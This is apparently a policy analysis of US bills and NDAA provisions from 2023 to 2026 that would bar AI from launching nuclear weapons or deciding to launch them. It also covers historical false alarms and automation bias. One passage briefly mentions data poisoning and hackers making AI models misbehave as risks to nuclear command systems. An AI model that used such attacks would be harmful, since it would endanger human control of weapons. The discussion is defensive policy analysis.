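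The heading of section 4 refers to deploying nuclear weapons, but its text forbids only using a fully automatic launch system. Under that wording, the Pentagon could research such a system, build it and perhaps even install it, and would break the law only when the system launched a weapon or began to choose targets. A launch caused by a malfunction or a break-in would also fall outside the ban, since nobody would be spending money to use the system for a launch.

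### The two definitions

Section 4 gives "autonomous weapons system" the meaning it has in Directive 3000.09 on the date of enactment, so the Pentagon could not later shrink the ban by rewriting its own directive. This would also lock in the directive's weak points. The definition covers weapons that "can select and engage targets" without further action by an operator, including those that an operator supervises and can override.

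The Department of Defense also defined a semi-autonomous weapon system, which is "intended to" strike only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find and track potential targets, suggest them to the operator, rank the chosen ones and even decide when to fire. The earlier definition depends on what a weapon can do and this one on what its owners intend, so a weapon could meet both. Just Security, an online journal of law and security, pointed out in 2026 that some weapons able to act fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

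The bill defines meaningful human control as human control of "the selection and engagement of targets" and "the time, location, and manner of use". This is stricter than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" because it lists what the human must control and requires control of everything listed. But the definition uses the word "control" to define control, and it doesn't explain "meaningful". It also doesn't specify which human must have control, how much that person must know, how long they must have to think, or whether they can exercise control in advance.

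That last omission makes the prohibition hard to interpret. An autonomous weapon, by definition, selects and engages targets without further human action. If control must be exercised at the moment of use, no weapon acting autonomously could be under such control, and the phrase "not subject to meaningful human control" adds nothing. If switching the weapon on or being able to stop it counts as control, the phrase creates an exception, but the text doesn't make clear how large it is.

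### Four cases

The closest real counterpart to the sponsors' story is the Soviet Perimeter system, which was built to retaliate after the leadership's death. The Act would probably bar an American version that had no duty officers and launched its missiles as soon as sensors reported explosions and the links to the leadership failed, but the ban would be less secure than the title suggests. No human would control the time of use, so the system would lack meaningful human control as the Act defines it. But that definition applies only to autonomous weapon systems. If planners had fixed every target years before, a Pentagon lawyer could call the system semi-autonomous, since it would strike only chosen targets and the directive lets software time the firing.

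A fair answer is that the directive defines an operator as a person who operates the weapon, which the planners were not, and the findings make the drafters' purpose clear. The Act would more easily cover a system that chose among several prepared responses according to the kind of attack, because that system would be selecting targets itself. Lieu's amendment to the defense bill that summer, as Fox News described it, avoided the problem by requiring human control for the launch of any nuclear weapon. The 2023 Act would probably have allowed the real Perimeter, because Soviet officers had to fire its command rockets themselves.

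The Act would allow software that picks targets for an officer to approve. The directive treats proposing targets to an operator as a semi-autonomous function, provided that the operator keeps the decision, and a planning program that controls no weapon is not a weapon system. Section 4 sets no standard for how carefully the officer must review the targets, so the legal result would be the same whether he studied each one for an hour or approved a hundred in a minute. The result is unclear only if the software sends its choices straight to the weapon and the officer can merely veto them. The weapon would then be autonomous under the directive, and the drafters did not say whether a veto amounts to "control". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate ban on AI in nuclear targeting in June 2026, which suggests that she did not think human approval was enough.

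The ban also deliberately leaves out launches that a president orders because of a false warning. Warning software is not a weapon system, and a president who believes a false warning still chooses the targets and the time. The commission that the sponsors quote wanted AI in early warning because it thought AI could eliminate some false detections by checking one sensor's report against others. The posture review's pledge does cover actions critical to "informing" the president's decision, and the sponsors copied that word into their fifth finding. But section 4 has no similar provision, so the Act would keep the decision with a human without regulating the information given to him. Markey and Lieu's other bill of that April would restrict the president rather than AI, by requiring Congress to approve a first strike.

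In the last case, a president has two minutes and one recommended option on the screen. The Act would allow this launch because the president approves the targets and gives the order, and the program that made the recommendation launches nothing. A president with only one option arguably has no control over the choice, but the bill's definition of "meaningful" human control sets no minimum of time, information or alternatives. Even a generous judge would have trouble finding a violation, because the test of human control applies only once there is an autonomous weapon. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Pentagon, examines the shortage of time. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2024) describes the Act's aim as never letting AI decide on a launch "on its own". In this case the AI does not act on its own, although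 its recommendation may have settled the matter.

### What happens to someone who breaks a funding ban

The bill has no penalty clause, so enforcement would depend on the Antideficiency Act, a general statute that forbids federal officials to spend money Congress has not made available. An agency that violates the act must report the violation to the president and Congress. The officials responsible can lose their jobs, and anyone who violates it knowingly and willfully can be fined up to $5,000 and imprisoned for up to two years. In practice the sanctions are administrative, and no official is known to have stood trial under the statute.

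A 2014 case shows how a funding ban works when a president thinks he has a military reason to act. That May, the Pentagon moved five detainees out of Guantánamo Bay in exchange for a captured American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl. Congress had barred spending on such transfers without 30 days' notice, which the Pentagon did not give. In August, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, concluded that the Pentagon had broken the funding ban and the Antideficiency Act. The administration replied that the notice rule would have interfered with the president's constitutional duties, and nobody was prosecuted.

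An auditor's opinion would be of little use after a nuclear launch, and no court could act in the half hour before one. Any effect of the bill's ban would come years earlier, when budget officers and lawyers asked whether anyone could lawfully use a proposed system. Contractors might also hesitate to build a system with no lawful use. But the bill does not require the Pentagon to report on its launch systems or certify that they comply. Because many details of nuclear command and control are secret, members of Congress would depend on the executive branch to tell them of a breach.

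### The objection that the bill only repeats policy

The sponsors opened the bill to the charge of redundancy by saying, in a press release reprinted by Framingham Source, that it would "codify the Department's existing policy". If the Pentagon already keeps a human in the loop, a law requiring it to do so would not prevent anything that was about to happen.

The bill would put only part of the posture review's pledge into law, because the pledge also covers the information a president receives. On weapons, the bill is stricter than existing policy. Section 4 has no equivalent of the directive's senior review, through which officials can approve an autonomous weapon, or of its emergency waiver.

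The sponsors replied that an administration can change policy without asking Congress, and the law supports their point. Even the rule that the president decides on nuclear use rests largely on tradition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, which traces it to a 1948 National Security Council paper that later official documents have reaffirmed. A president who wanted to hand part of that authority to a machine would mostly be revising the executive branch's own documents. There could also be pressure to do so. Some senior defense officials have said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

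Events in 2026 strengthened the reply. In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of a hasty revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped weapons into service, shortened testing or left commanders less room for their own judgment. A single senator could do little more than write a letter, because the directive belongs to the Pentagon.

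Still, the episode concerned autonomous weapons in general, and the same administration had repeated the nuclear pledge only a month earlier. It shows how quickly a president can reopen such a policy, but it isn't evidence that anyone meant to reopen this one. A president could also claim, as in the Bergdahl case, that the Constitution allowed him to ignore a statute. But he could not repeal the statute on his own, whereas he could withdraw a posture review.

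## How the nuclear ban was rewritten between 2023 and 2026

While the Block Nuclear Launch Act was stuck in committee, its sponsors and other members of Congress tried between 2023 and 2026 to put some version of the ban into three defense policy bills and a spending bill. Several senators also wrote separate bills. The only provision that has become law, in 2024, does not prohibit anything. Drafters changed the wording at almost every stage, sometimes by only a word or two, and those changes determined which kinds of machine launch the ban would cover.

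### Lieu's amendments of 2023

On June 29, 2023, Lieu proposed an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023), the House's working text of the fiscal 2024 NDAA. The amendment would have ordered the defense secretary to ensure that "meaningful human control is required to launch any nuclear weapon", and it repeated the 2023 Act's definition of that control.

The amendment was much shorter than the Act and in some ways stronger. Lieu left out the term "autonomous weapons system", so lawyers could not have avoided the rule by classifying a launch system as semi-autonomous. The Act forbade only spending money to use such a system, but the amendment's duty to ensure human control would have applied from the start of design. The Act does not cover a launch caused by a malfunction or an intruder, but under the amendment such a launch would arguably have shown that the secretary had failed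 in his duty. However, the amendment dropped the funding prohibition, which is backed by the Antideficiency Act, and a secretary who neglects a general duty faces little more than a hostile hearing.

Two Republicans, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona and Zachary Nunn of Iowa, supported the amendment, according to Fox News. It was one of more than 1,300 proposals under consideration for a House floor vote.

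Lieu's revised amendment of July 10 kept the order to the secretary but dropped the definition of "meaningful human control". He may have found that members would accept the phrase more readily if they did not have to agree on what it meant. This weakened the amendment considerably, because the Pentagon had no definition of its own. Directive 3000.09 refers only to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Officials could have decided that a president's standing instruction, given years before an attack, was enough control. The June definition would have made that interpretation very hard to defend, because no human would have controlled the time of use.

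Representative Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts proposed an amendment requiring the Pentagon to follow the State Department's February 2023 declaration on military AI, which then called for human control of actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. The amendment would have made this voluntary principle mandatory and, unlike Lieu's texts, covered the information a president receives. It would also have tied the Pentagon to a declaration whose nuclear provision was soon removed.

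In September Lieu turned to the defense spending bill. The NDAA sets policy and authorizes programs, but the money comes from separate appropriations acts. His *Amendment to H.R. 4365, as Reported* (2023) would have barred anyone from using that bill's funds "to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control". This restored the funding ban, and with it the threat of penalties under the Antideficiency Act, but again did not define "meaningful human control". It also covered only one year's funds, so its supporters would have had to win the same vote every year.

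None of these texts became law, and neither did the version Markey filed in the Senate that July. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from the advocacy group Encode, celebrates the first law on AI in nuclear weapons systems. In it, Sunny Gandhi, a vice president of Encode, said in December 2024 that until then there had been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems".

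### The provision that passed in 2024

That law was *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. Its heading describes a sense of Congress on using AI "to support strategic deterrence", and its first half favors that use. In Congress's opinion, AI could make strategic communications and early warning networks more secure, make war planning more efficient, and improve the models scientists use to maintain the weapons stockpile. Congress adds that the military must take particular care not to make its most important weapons easier to compromise.

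Under the statement of policy that follows, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section lists three ways AI might do so: by affecting how the weapons work, by affecting the checks that confirm an order comes from the command authorities, or by eroding the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons.

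The last phrase takes the president's decision as given and requires people to act in carrying it out, though it is easy to misread as requiring a human to make the decision. It covers Lowther and McGiffin's dead hand more directly than the 2023 Act did. It does not cover a president who decides on a program's advice, and the first half encourages the use of AI in early warning, where it could influence what the president believes.

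The reference to checking orders is also new. A launch crew that relied on AI to confirm an order might act on a forged one. The 2023 Act would not have covered this case because the crew's software is not an autonomous weapon.

The new section improves coverage but has much less force. It uses "should not" where the 2023 Act forbade spending, so a Pentagon official could ignore it without violating a legal requirement. It also contains no penalty, reporting duty or definition of a nuclear safeguard.

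Encode describes the result in stronger terms, as a guarantee that final authorization "remains firmly under human control". The group had reason to present the provision generously, since by its own account it helped develop key parts of the text, worked with the offices of both armed services committees, and led a coalition that included former defense officials, arms control experts and AI safety researchers. It names Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs of California as the measure's champions in Congress. If that is right, Markey and Lieu, two of the 2023 Act's four sponsors, accepted a declaration after failing to get a prohibition.

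Another advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, urged Congress in *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* to extend the human-in-the-loop policy to every strategic decision to escalate violence in a theater of war. The group conceded that AI might be able to pick a suitable target but argued that AI should never decide whether to start a war.

Biden had also settled for a declaration. On November 16, 2024, about five weeks before he signed the NDAA, he and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their understanding covers that decision, which section 1638 does not, and fulfills part of what the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked for in 2021. But it is not a treaty, it does not include Russia, and neither government can check whether the other is keeping it.

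### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

The ban returned to Congress in 2026 because of a dispute that was mostly about other uses of AI. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring companies that sell AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against two uses: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March, a step the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented.

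Neither safeguard was specifically about nuclear weapons, but the dispute mattered for the launch ban because of the word "lawful". If suppliers cannot set limits by contract, the only limits left are those that Congress and the Pentagon impose. On nuclear launch, Congress had so far imposed only the "should not" of section 1638. The Pentagon still had its pledge to keep a human in the loop, but Hegseth's order implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints on AI.

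A company's contract terms would have been a poor substitute for a statute, because they cover only that company's models and the company can change them. But Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon made Buck's 2023 argument for turning policy into law much easier to explain. Democratic senators began to introduce bills, which Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout* presents as a response to the quarrel.

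### Slotkin's ban on "execution"

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on March 17, while the dispute was under way. The bill would bar the Pentagon from three uses of AI. First, the Pentagon could not use AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The other two banned uses, lethal autonomous weapons without enough human judgment and the monitoring of people in the United States without an individual legal basis, closely resemble those that Anthropic had refused to allow.

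Unlike the 2023 Act, the bill commands the Pentagon directly instead of cutting off money, which is simpler but easier for a president to contest. It also drops the penalty clause. It adds detonation to the ban, so it would apply to a weapon already in the air.

Most importantly, Slotkin replaced "autonomous weapons system" with "artificial intelligence", as a 2020 statute defines it. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, so the ban could apply to software that is not part of a weapon. Even a simple automatic trigger might count as AI, although a lawyer could argue that Congress did not mean to include such devices.

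The weak point in the bill is the word "execution", which bars machines only from carrying out a launch. A summary from Senator Slotkin's office, *AI Guardrails Act*, says the decision to launch should stay with the commander in chief, "not machines". But if an AI system decided that the country was under attack and told human crews to fire, the Pentagon could claim that it had obeyed the text because the crews executed the launch.

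Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive the ban on conventional autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time. He would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required it and that the system was no more likely to go against the commander's intent than trained people doing the same job. The nuclear ban has no waiver, so letting a machine launch nuclear weapons would be illegal even if it made fewer mistakes than people. According to her office's summary, this is because some decisions must stay with humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making".

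Slotkin's bill includes a sense of Congress that calls on the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively", and she did not present the bill as an attempt to slow military AI. Section 1638 had also combined encouragement with caution, and the Senate committee did so again in June. The 2023 Act had offered supporters of military AI much less.

### Gillibrand adds targeting

Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, who sits on the same committee, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on June 2. She kept Slotkin's wording on launch and detonation and added a ban on using AI for "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon". This would arguably prohibit an arrangement that the 2023 Act allowed, in which software proposes targets and an officer approves them. An officer who chooses from an AI-generated list has arguably used AI for the selection, however carefully he reads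 it. The Pentagon could reply that the officer made the selection and the software only suggested it, and the bill does not define "selection".

Senator Gillibrand's office called this an "absolute prohibition" in *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), but the bill's text is less clear. Section 6 bars the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets or execute a launch. Section 3 lists the same two uses among "high-consequence" applications that the Pentagon may deploy once a senior official approves them in writing. Read alone, section 3 implies that an official could approve a launch executed by AI. Section 6's "may not" should prevail, but a drafter who wanted an absolute ban would have removed these uses from section 3's list.

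Warning software could need approval even though the ban does not cover it, because Gillibrand's office counts nuclear command and control among the high-consequence uses. Before deployment, the approving official would have to ensure realistic testing, written documentation of known limitations and failure modes, and fallback procedures in case the system failed. The official would rank no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

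Congress would receive notice of a new category of such uses at least 15 days before its first deployment, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances. The 2023 Act had no reporting requirement.

The bill also specifies some of what human control requires, which the 2023 Act left vague. Each high-consequence system would need a named decision-maker or chain of decision-makers who are trained in how the system fails, informed about the basis of its recommendations, and able in practice to override it. The bill qualifies all these requirements with "as appropriate", and the information requirement also with "to the extent technically feasible". Even so, the president with two minutes and one option would fit this standard badly, although the 2023 Act would have allowed that launch.

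Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* six days later. It mainly sets design rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and according to Gizmodo it would also bar AI in some cases involving nuclear weapons. Under one rule, an unmanned platform that lost contact with its operators could not select and attack targets on its own unless an authorized person had chosen them beforehand. A dead-hand system like Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built for lost communications, would satisfy this rule because its planners would have chosen the targets in advance.

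### The Senate committee's ban on the "decision"

The version that went furthest began as a bill introduced on June 8 by Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the defense spending bill. The committee finished work on its fiscal 2027 NDAA on June 10. Its text on autonomous weapons and military AI largely follows the Reed-Coons bill, with substantial parts of another bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Two days left little time for persuasion, so Reed had probably settled most of the wording with the Republican majority beforehand. The majority put the language in the draft's base text, so its supporters did not need a separate vote on an amendment.

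According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text would categorically prohibit the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The association says the 2023 sponsors had sought this, although their operative clause did not cover the decision itself. The committee did not include Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting.

Slotkin's clause and the committee's clause may each miss a case that the other covers. The committee's wording plainly covers an AI system that decides to launch and leaves human crews to carry out the order, but Slotkin's word "execution" might not. Slotkin's clause would stop a dead hand, a system that launches automatically when sensors report explosions, because a machine would execute the launch. The committee's clause might not, because a defender of the system could say that the president made the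 decision in peacetime and the machine merely applied it. A lawyer would then have to argue that "initiate" refers to the moment of attack, which is a reasonable reading but not a certain one. Barring AI from both the decision and the execution would close both gaps with a few more words.

Read broadly, the committee's clause on using AI "for" a decision would restrict programs that advise the president to launch. The committee probably did not mean this, since it declined to bar AI even from choosing the targets.

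The rest of the package largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The AI provisions in *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's reported text, begin with a section on creating an "ecosystem" for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) "at scale and speed".

The package would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would keep records of how its systems selected targets and a repository of failures and near misses, which could eventually supply some of the accident data that scenario bills lack. The committee put the Pentagon's operational testing office in charge of checking these systems, though the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

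### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

On June 5, five days before the committee finished, President Trump signed the memorandum ordering a new Directive 3000.09. The order exposed a weakness in the 2023 Act that had hardly mattered while the directive was stable. The Act would use the directive's definition as it stood on the day of enactment, so it would protect the ban only against later rewrites. If Congress passed the Act after a rewrite, it would adopt whatever definition the administration had just written.

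The 2026 bills deal with this in several ways, though some were drafted before the memorandum. Slotkin's nuclear ban does not depend on the directive, and her rules on other autonomous weapons cite the version dated January 25, 2023. Gillibrand wrote the definitions into her bill. The Senate committee would turn the directive's senior review of autonomous weapons into law, so that a new directive could not abolish it.

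The House Armed Services Committee, by contrast, approved a sparer bill on the same day that Trump signed the memorandum. It would have the Pentagon itself update the directive and take many of the Senate's concerns into account, but it leaves the content largely to officials. *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), faulted the House draft for failing to strengthen human oversight and control. Neither ARI nor the Arms Control Association reports a ban on AI nuclear launch in the House bill.

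### Where the ban stands

The House passed its bill on July 22, as Speaker Johnson's office announced in *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The vote was mainly along party lines, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). The first 262 floor amendments listed in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* include none on AI and nuclear launch and none from Lieu or Beyer. Two cover related subjects, and the House adopted both by voice vote as part of large blocks of amendments. One, from André Carson of Indiana, would require the Pentagon to publish unclassified summaries of its reports on autonomous weapons policy. The other, from Emily Randall of Washington, would extend through 2035 the yearly check of the nuclear command system's resistance to cyberattack.

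In the Senate, a July 14 vote to open debate on the defense bill failed, 50 to 46. MeriTalk reported that the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the overall level of spending. The bill Democrats were blocking contained the strongest launch ban any committee had approved, but AI was not among their stated reasons. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include limits on military AI in the final version. Congress had not finished the bill by early December.

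The nuclear clause has a fair chance of surviving. Republicans on the Senate committee have already accepted it, it costs nothing, and the administration repeated the pledge to keep a human in the loop as recently as May. Just Security wrote over the summer that the NDAA was increasingly likely to contain substantive rules on military AI.

The main threat to the nuclear clause is that it belongs to a larger package on autonomous weapons, which the House and the Pentagon have more reason to resist. Negotiators could drop the whole package, including the clause, or keep only the clause because it is the least disputed part. They could also soften it into another statement of policy, which would add little to section 1638. If they reach no agreement before this Congress ends in early January 2027, all unenacted bills will lapse, including Slotkin's, Gillibrand's and Schiff's.

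The table sets out the main versions. "Targeting" means the use of AI to choose nuclear targets.

| Version | Legal force | What it bars | Targeting | Exceptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch Act, April 2023 | Funding ban for every fiscal year | Use of an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control to launch | Only if the weapon itself selects targets | None | Died in committee |
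| Lieu's defense amendment, June 2023 | Duty on the defense secretary | Any launch without meaningful human control, with a definition | Yes, through the definition | None | Lieu replaced it in July |
| Lieu's revised amendment, July 2023 | Duty on the defense secretary | Any launch without meaningful human control, with no definition | Unclear | None | Did not become law |
| Lieu's spending amendment, September 2023 | Funding ban on one year's bill | Any launch without meaningful human control, with no definition | Unclear | None | Did not become law |
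| Section 1638, December 2024 | Statement of policy | Nothing; AI "should not" compromise safeguards | No | Not applicable | Law |
| Slotkin's bill, March 2026 | Direct prohibition on the Pentagon | AI executing a launch or detonation | No | None for nuclear weapons | Not law |
| Gillibrand's bill, June 2026 | Direct prohibition on the Pentagon | AI selecting nuclear targets, or executing a launch or detonation | Yes | None intended, though section 3 implies an approval route | Not law; the committee left out targeting |
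| Senate committee's fiscal 2027 NDAA, June 2026 | Prohibition, if enacted | AI in any decision to initiate a launch or detonation | No | None | Committee approved it; no Senate vote on passage by mid-October |
| House's fiscal 2027 NDAA, July 2026 | Instruction to update Directive 3000.09 | No reported ban on AI launch | No | Not applicable | Passed the House |

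## How AI could contribute to nuclear war, and what a launch ban would prevent

Every version of the launch ban covers machines that launch nuclear weapons or decide to launch them. Specialists see that as only one of several ways AI could help start a nuclear war. In February 2026, more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks met in Washington to discuss the subject, and Senator Markey was among the speakers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarizes the meeting, sorts possible uses of AI in nuclear forces into eight categories, including weapons research, maintenance, monitoring, planning and advice to the president. A fully automated launch is the extreme end of one category.

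### What the military uses AI for, and what it rules out

General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, told a Pentagon intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. The 2023 Act would forbid roughly what he ruled out, and it would not restrict the advisory uses he endorsed.

As far as outsiders can tell, the military has been slow to add AI to NC3. The warning system already uses rule-based AI. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop thought the military was probably also exploring machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, but they could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Much NC3 equipment is too old to run modern AI, and its replacement was at an early stage, so the participants saw a chance to decide where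 AI belongs before anyone installs it. That chance may not last long, because in January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy that treats adopting AI as a race.

The workshop rated maintenance and logistics as low-risk uses and planning, targeting and decision support as high-risk ones. The uses differ in whether people have the time and real-world data to check the software's output. Engineers can inspect a part that a program predicts will fail, but nobody has data from a nuclear war to check a prediction of how an adversary would respond to a strike. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, makes a similar distinction, seeing benefits in planning and predictive maintenance as long as people still make the critical decisions.

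### The pathways specialists describe

Few people advocate the sponsors' scenario, in which a machine launches nuclear weapons by itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* advises against automated retaliation as highly risky. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch to a machine, now or later. The Soviet leadership's rejection of a fully automatic Perimeter supports that view. But governments have a motive to automate. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control. A government that badly wanted its threats believed might therefore accept the risk.

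False or misread warnings are a more familiar danger. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that AI early-warning systems could produce false conclusions that look accurate, and in the worst case report an attack that is not happening. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* counts early warning among AI's stabilizing uses, because software that processes more satellite and radar data could give leaders more time.

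AI advice could also influence a launch decision. Supporters hope AI will give a president more time to decide. Some workshop participants feared that quick analysis would instead encourage leaders to decide quickly, speeding up the whole conflict. One panelist at the 2026 meeting added that delay can itself calm a crisis, because human diplomacy is slow. Retired General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's AI center, worries more about overconfidence than speed. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes his 2025 warning that software that merges many sources into one picture "may create false confidence" in the information leaders rely on.

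Using AI to track an enemy's weapons could cause a war even if the nuclear command system used no AI. Submarines and mobile missiles deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them all. If AI could find them, a government might fear losing its weapons in a first strike and decide in a crisis to fire them while it still could. It might also build more of them in peacetime. This could happen even if the tracking worked badly, as long as the government believed it worked.

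An adversary might also use data poisoning, which means corrupting the data that an AI system learns from or relies on so that it fails in a way the attacker has chosen. Every new program in NC3 also gives intruders another possible way in. Workshop participants noted that hackers can make even supposedly secure AI models misbehave almost immediately, and that nuclear and conventional forces share some networks. A model installed for conventional operations could therefore affect nuclear ones unintentionally.

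These dangers could also combine, for example if an intruder caused a false warning that an AI adviser then treated as reliable. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that no current model or simulation can capture the whole system in a real crisis. Exercises help but cannot show that a given combination is safe.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

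False warning has the longest record of all these pathways. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, counted the conferences that American duty officers held to evaluate warnings. In 1979, officers held 1,544 routine conferences and 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four times in 1979 and 1980, they escalated to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people. They had never called a missile attack conference, the final stage, which includes the president.

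One of the four came on November 9, 1979, when warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The warning came from attack simulation software that was running as a test on the computers of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles, and somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but the archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise failure. The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to be confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard.

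In June 1980, a single faulty chip caused false warnings of a missile attack. At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but they still sent bomber crews to start their engines as a precaution. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Carter, the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the SAC count then jumped to 200, and twelve minutes after the first warning the Pentagon's command center also began to show 200 missiles. Soon afterward it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

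The officers concluded within minutes that the data were false because, according to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the missiles appeared in no logical sequence, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other posts a message in the format of an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip, which cost 46 cents, was replacing some zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending.

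On June 6, engineers were running the system in the same configuration to find the fault when the false alarm happened again, and SAC crews started their engines a second time. Brown told Carter that a program installed after the first alarm to catch the error had failed. He considered the situation "very serious" and expected an unrelated fault to cause another false alert one day. He relied on "human safeguards" to prevent anything irreversible.

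Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war. But according to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officers might have been jumpier and launched the bombers if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Soviet missile launches did cause a threat assessment conference in March 1980, when submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise.

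One of the alarms may have come within a minute of reaching the president. According to Robert Gates's memoir, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, and eventually told him that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 3, 1980. The story is secondhand, so its details need some caution.

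In the best-known false alarm, on September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that several American Minuteman missiles were on their way, according to UPI (2019). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning center near Moscow, decided that the alert was false and told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for a missile in flight, as the Irregular Warfare Center explains.

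A launch ban would have changed nothing in these cases, because no machine had the power to launch and people were already judging the warnings. An American statute also would not have applied to Petrov's superiors. The alarms still show why the rule behind the ban is sound, because Lowther and McGiffin's proposed dead hand would have had to recognize the 1979 simulation as false on its own. Perimeter would have been safer, since it was designed to wait for actual nuclear explosions.

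In the June 1980 alarms, the human safeguard depended on officers being able to compare the computer's totals with the sensor readings on the same boards, and one post with another. Software that merged everything into a single assessment could prevent those comparisons, leaving the person in charge with much less reason to doubt the machine. Gillibrand's rule that decision-makers should know the basis of a system's recommendations comes closest to addressing this problem.

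### How often people accept a machine's mistake

The officers in 1980 did not believe a machine that was clearly malfunctioning. Psychologists call it automation bias when people accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it, and algorithm aversion when they reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, responded to advice when deciding whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the image hidden. In most rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI system or a human analyst, whether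 the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

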